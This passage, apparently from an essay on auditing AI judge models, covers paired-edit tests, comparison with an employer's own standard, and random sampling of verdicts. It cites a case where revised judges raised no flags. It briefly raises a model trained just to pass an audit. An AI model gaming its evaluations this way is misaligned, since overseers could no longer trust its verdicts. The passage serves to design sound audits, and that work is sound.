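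A test with paired edits is much harder to pass by writing good explanations, because it measures the judge's verdicts and not what it writes about them. A judge that gives a muddled writing sample the same score as a clear one fails, whatever its explanation. The auditor has to use both edits that should change the verdict and edits that shouldn't. A judge that never changes its verdict gets a perfect score on the second kind, and one that changes it after every edit gets a perfect score on the first. Averaging the two scores would give both of these useless judges 50%. Using new edits in each audit, which the developer hasn't seen, also makes it harder to train a model just to pass the test.

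The comparison with the employer's own standard is similarly hard to fake, as long as the employer judges a sample of cases before seeing the model's verdicts. An employer who first reads a polished argument for Ortiz may adopt it.

An auditor can run these checks on a sample of verdicts. If 100 verdicts chosen at random contain no undeclared premise, the true rate is probably below 3%, because a rate of 3% would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). When one label is rare, the auditor should sample it separately. At MagicSchool, where 0.6% of the original judges' flags were correct, reading any 50 flags would have exposed the problem. But according to the company's paper, *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, 8 of the 21 revised judges raised no flags on the benchmark. To audit those judges, someone has to read cases they passed, or plant some moderate failures and see whether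 they flag them.
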